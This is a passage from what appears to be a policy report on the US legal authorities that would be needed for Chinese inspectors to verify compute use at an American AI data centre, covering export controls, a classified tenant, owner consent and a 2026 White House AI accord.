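Under the Commerce Department's export regulations, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, which lawyers call a deemed export. Looking at equipment counts only if it reveals controlled technology. A Chinese inspector could therefore count closed servers and read a power meter without triggering this rule, but reading a chip's controlled design files would be an export.

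Training code and model weights fall in between. Much ordinary software can be exported to China without a licence, but the Commerce Department can require one for a particular model, as it did for an Anthropic model in June 2026. Some of the chip rules exempt disclosures to foreign nationals inside the United States. This helps companies that employ Chinese engineers, but it would not cover a report that an inspector later sent to Beijing.

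A licence exception for governments and international organisations covers exports to inspectors under older treaties, including the IAEA and Euratom for nuclear safeguards and the OPCW for chemical inspections. There is no equivalent for AI inspections. The Commerce Department could add one by regulation, or give the owner a licence for each visit, so the President could solve most of this problem without Congress.

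Congress could also add to the legal obstacles. Lau and colleagues report that lawmakers want to add chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, including an updated AI OVERWATCH Act that would permanently ban Chinese remote access to the most advanced chips. If the agreement let inspectors in Beijing re-run a customer's job on the Texas chips to check a declaration, the ban could arguably prevent them from doing so. It would be much easier to write an exception for verification now than to obtain one later.

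Other controls apply to particular customers and to the devices. A defence contractor might store technical data about weapons at the site, and American arms regulations treat showing such data to a Chinese national as an export, which the State Department would normally refuse to license. A Justice Department rule restricts many commercial deals that would give China bulk personal data on Americans, though it exempts transactions that an international agreement authorises. The logging device could also need clearance before entry, because the Commerce Department can block the use of information technology from China that it considers a security risk.

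### The classified tenant

The owner cannot consent to an inspection of the locked hall, because the secrets there belong to the government. An employee who showed them to a Chinese inspector without authority could go to prison. The President could authorise the disclosure but would be very unlikely to, so in practice the agreement would need a national-security exclusion for the hall.

That exclusion would leave a large gap, because the hall's 8,000 chips could perform 10²⁴ operations in about a day and a half. The intelligence agency, or a developer working for it, could complete a banned run long before the next quarterly visit. China would also worry that cables linked the hall to the other 92,000 chips.

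Inspectors could address the second worry from outside the hall. They could confirm that only one narrow connection crossed the wall, too slow for the chips on both sides to train a model together. They could also count every chip that entered or left the hall. But these checks wouldn't show what the 8,000 chips were doing. A meter on the hall's power supply would show roughly how heavily they were being used, but the agency would probably refuse even a meter, since a jump in activity might reveal an intelligence operation.

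An American official with a security clearance could inspect the hall and certify that it had complied, but China would have to trust an American's word. The cleaner solution is to move the agency to a government site before inspections begin. China would know how many chips had moved, and every chip remaining at the Texas site would be open to inspection. The agency would give up the convenience of a commercial cloud, but it might want to leave anyway once Chinese equipment was running in the same building.

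If Congress copied the President's broad power of refusal from the 1998 act, the President could cite one classified customer as a reason to close all 100,000 chips to inspection. The new act should exclude only the classified hall and require the United States to report how many chips are inside.

### What the owner could agree to

In late 2026 the owner's consent is the only secure legal basis for a Chinese visit to the site. The owner could sign a contract with the American government to admit escorted inspectors, to let them count its chips and to install devices of its own. Consent would remove the Fourth Amendment problem for the owner's premises and records, and a company that agrees to a device cannot easily claim that the device is a taking. But the contract could not waive customers' rights, give inspectors access to the classified hall or remove the need for an export licence.

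To encourage such contracts, the government could ask for inspection rights in return for its large purchases of cloud computing. It could also write access terms into leases of the federal land it offers companies for AI data centres, including land at Savannah River, where the IAEA has inspected plutonium. These conditions would apply only to companies that wanted the contracts or the land. An owner that later refused entry might have to pay damages or give up the lease, but the inspectors would still need a warrant to get back in.

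The White House Accord on Super Intelligence shows how much leading AI companies would promise voluntarily. Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the one-page text. Under the accord, each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and put an independent committee of its board in charge of oversight.

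Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, by a former official of the committee that reviews foreign investment, compares the accord with the agreements the committee negotiates with companies. By law, those agreements must be effective, verifiable and enforceable. The accord mostly sets out what the companies "believe" each "should" do, and they say they "will" do only one thing, which is to meet regularly to establish standards. The criticism is fair, although the accord also states that the companies "are committed to" the controls and audits. A court would be unlikely to enforce either wording. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as telling the companies to police themselves.

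The accord would help foreign inspectors only a little. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor or testing method, so two companies' audits might not be comparable. The audits would examine whether a company's safety controls work, whereas the inspectors in Texas want to know how much computing took place. The companies that own much of the country's cloud capacity also did not sign. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting without signing.

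The accord could still be a useful first step. Its text allows for the possibility that the controls might one day become law, and a company that already works with an outside auditor will have records that an inspector could use. The PCAOB's inspectors in Hong Kong relied on working papers similar to these records.

### The authority for each kind of access

| Access | Authority available today | Authority missing |
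|---|---|---|
| Quarterly visits to count chips | The owner's consent, with visas from the executive | A statute with administrative warrants, and immunity for Chinese inspectors |
| Usage records | The owner can volunteer them to Chinese inspectors, though not freely to American escorts | A duty to keep and produce the records, and an exemption for the escorts |
| Permanent logging devices | The owner's consent, and clearance for any Chinese equipment | A statute or licence condition requiring them, with compensation if someone else owns them |
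| Customers' code, data and weights | The customer's consent, or a criminal warrant if American officials suspect a crime | A warrant procedure for verification, and clear notice in cloud contracts |
| Annual challenge inspection | The owner's consent | A statute that sets the standard of evidence and provides a judge at short notice |
| Export-controlled technology | A licence from the Commerce Department | An exception for AI inspectors like the ones for the IAEA and the OPCW |
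| The classified hall | The President can authorise access or refuse it | A narrow exclusion in the agreement and the act, with a duty to report the number of chips |
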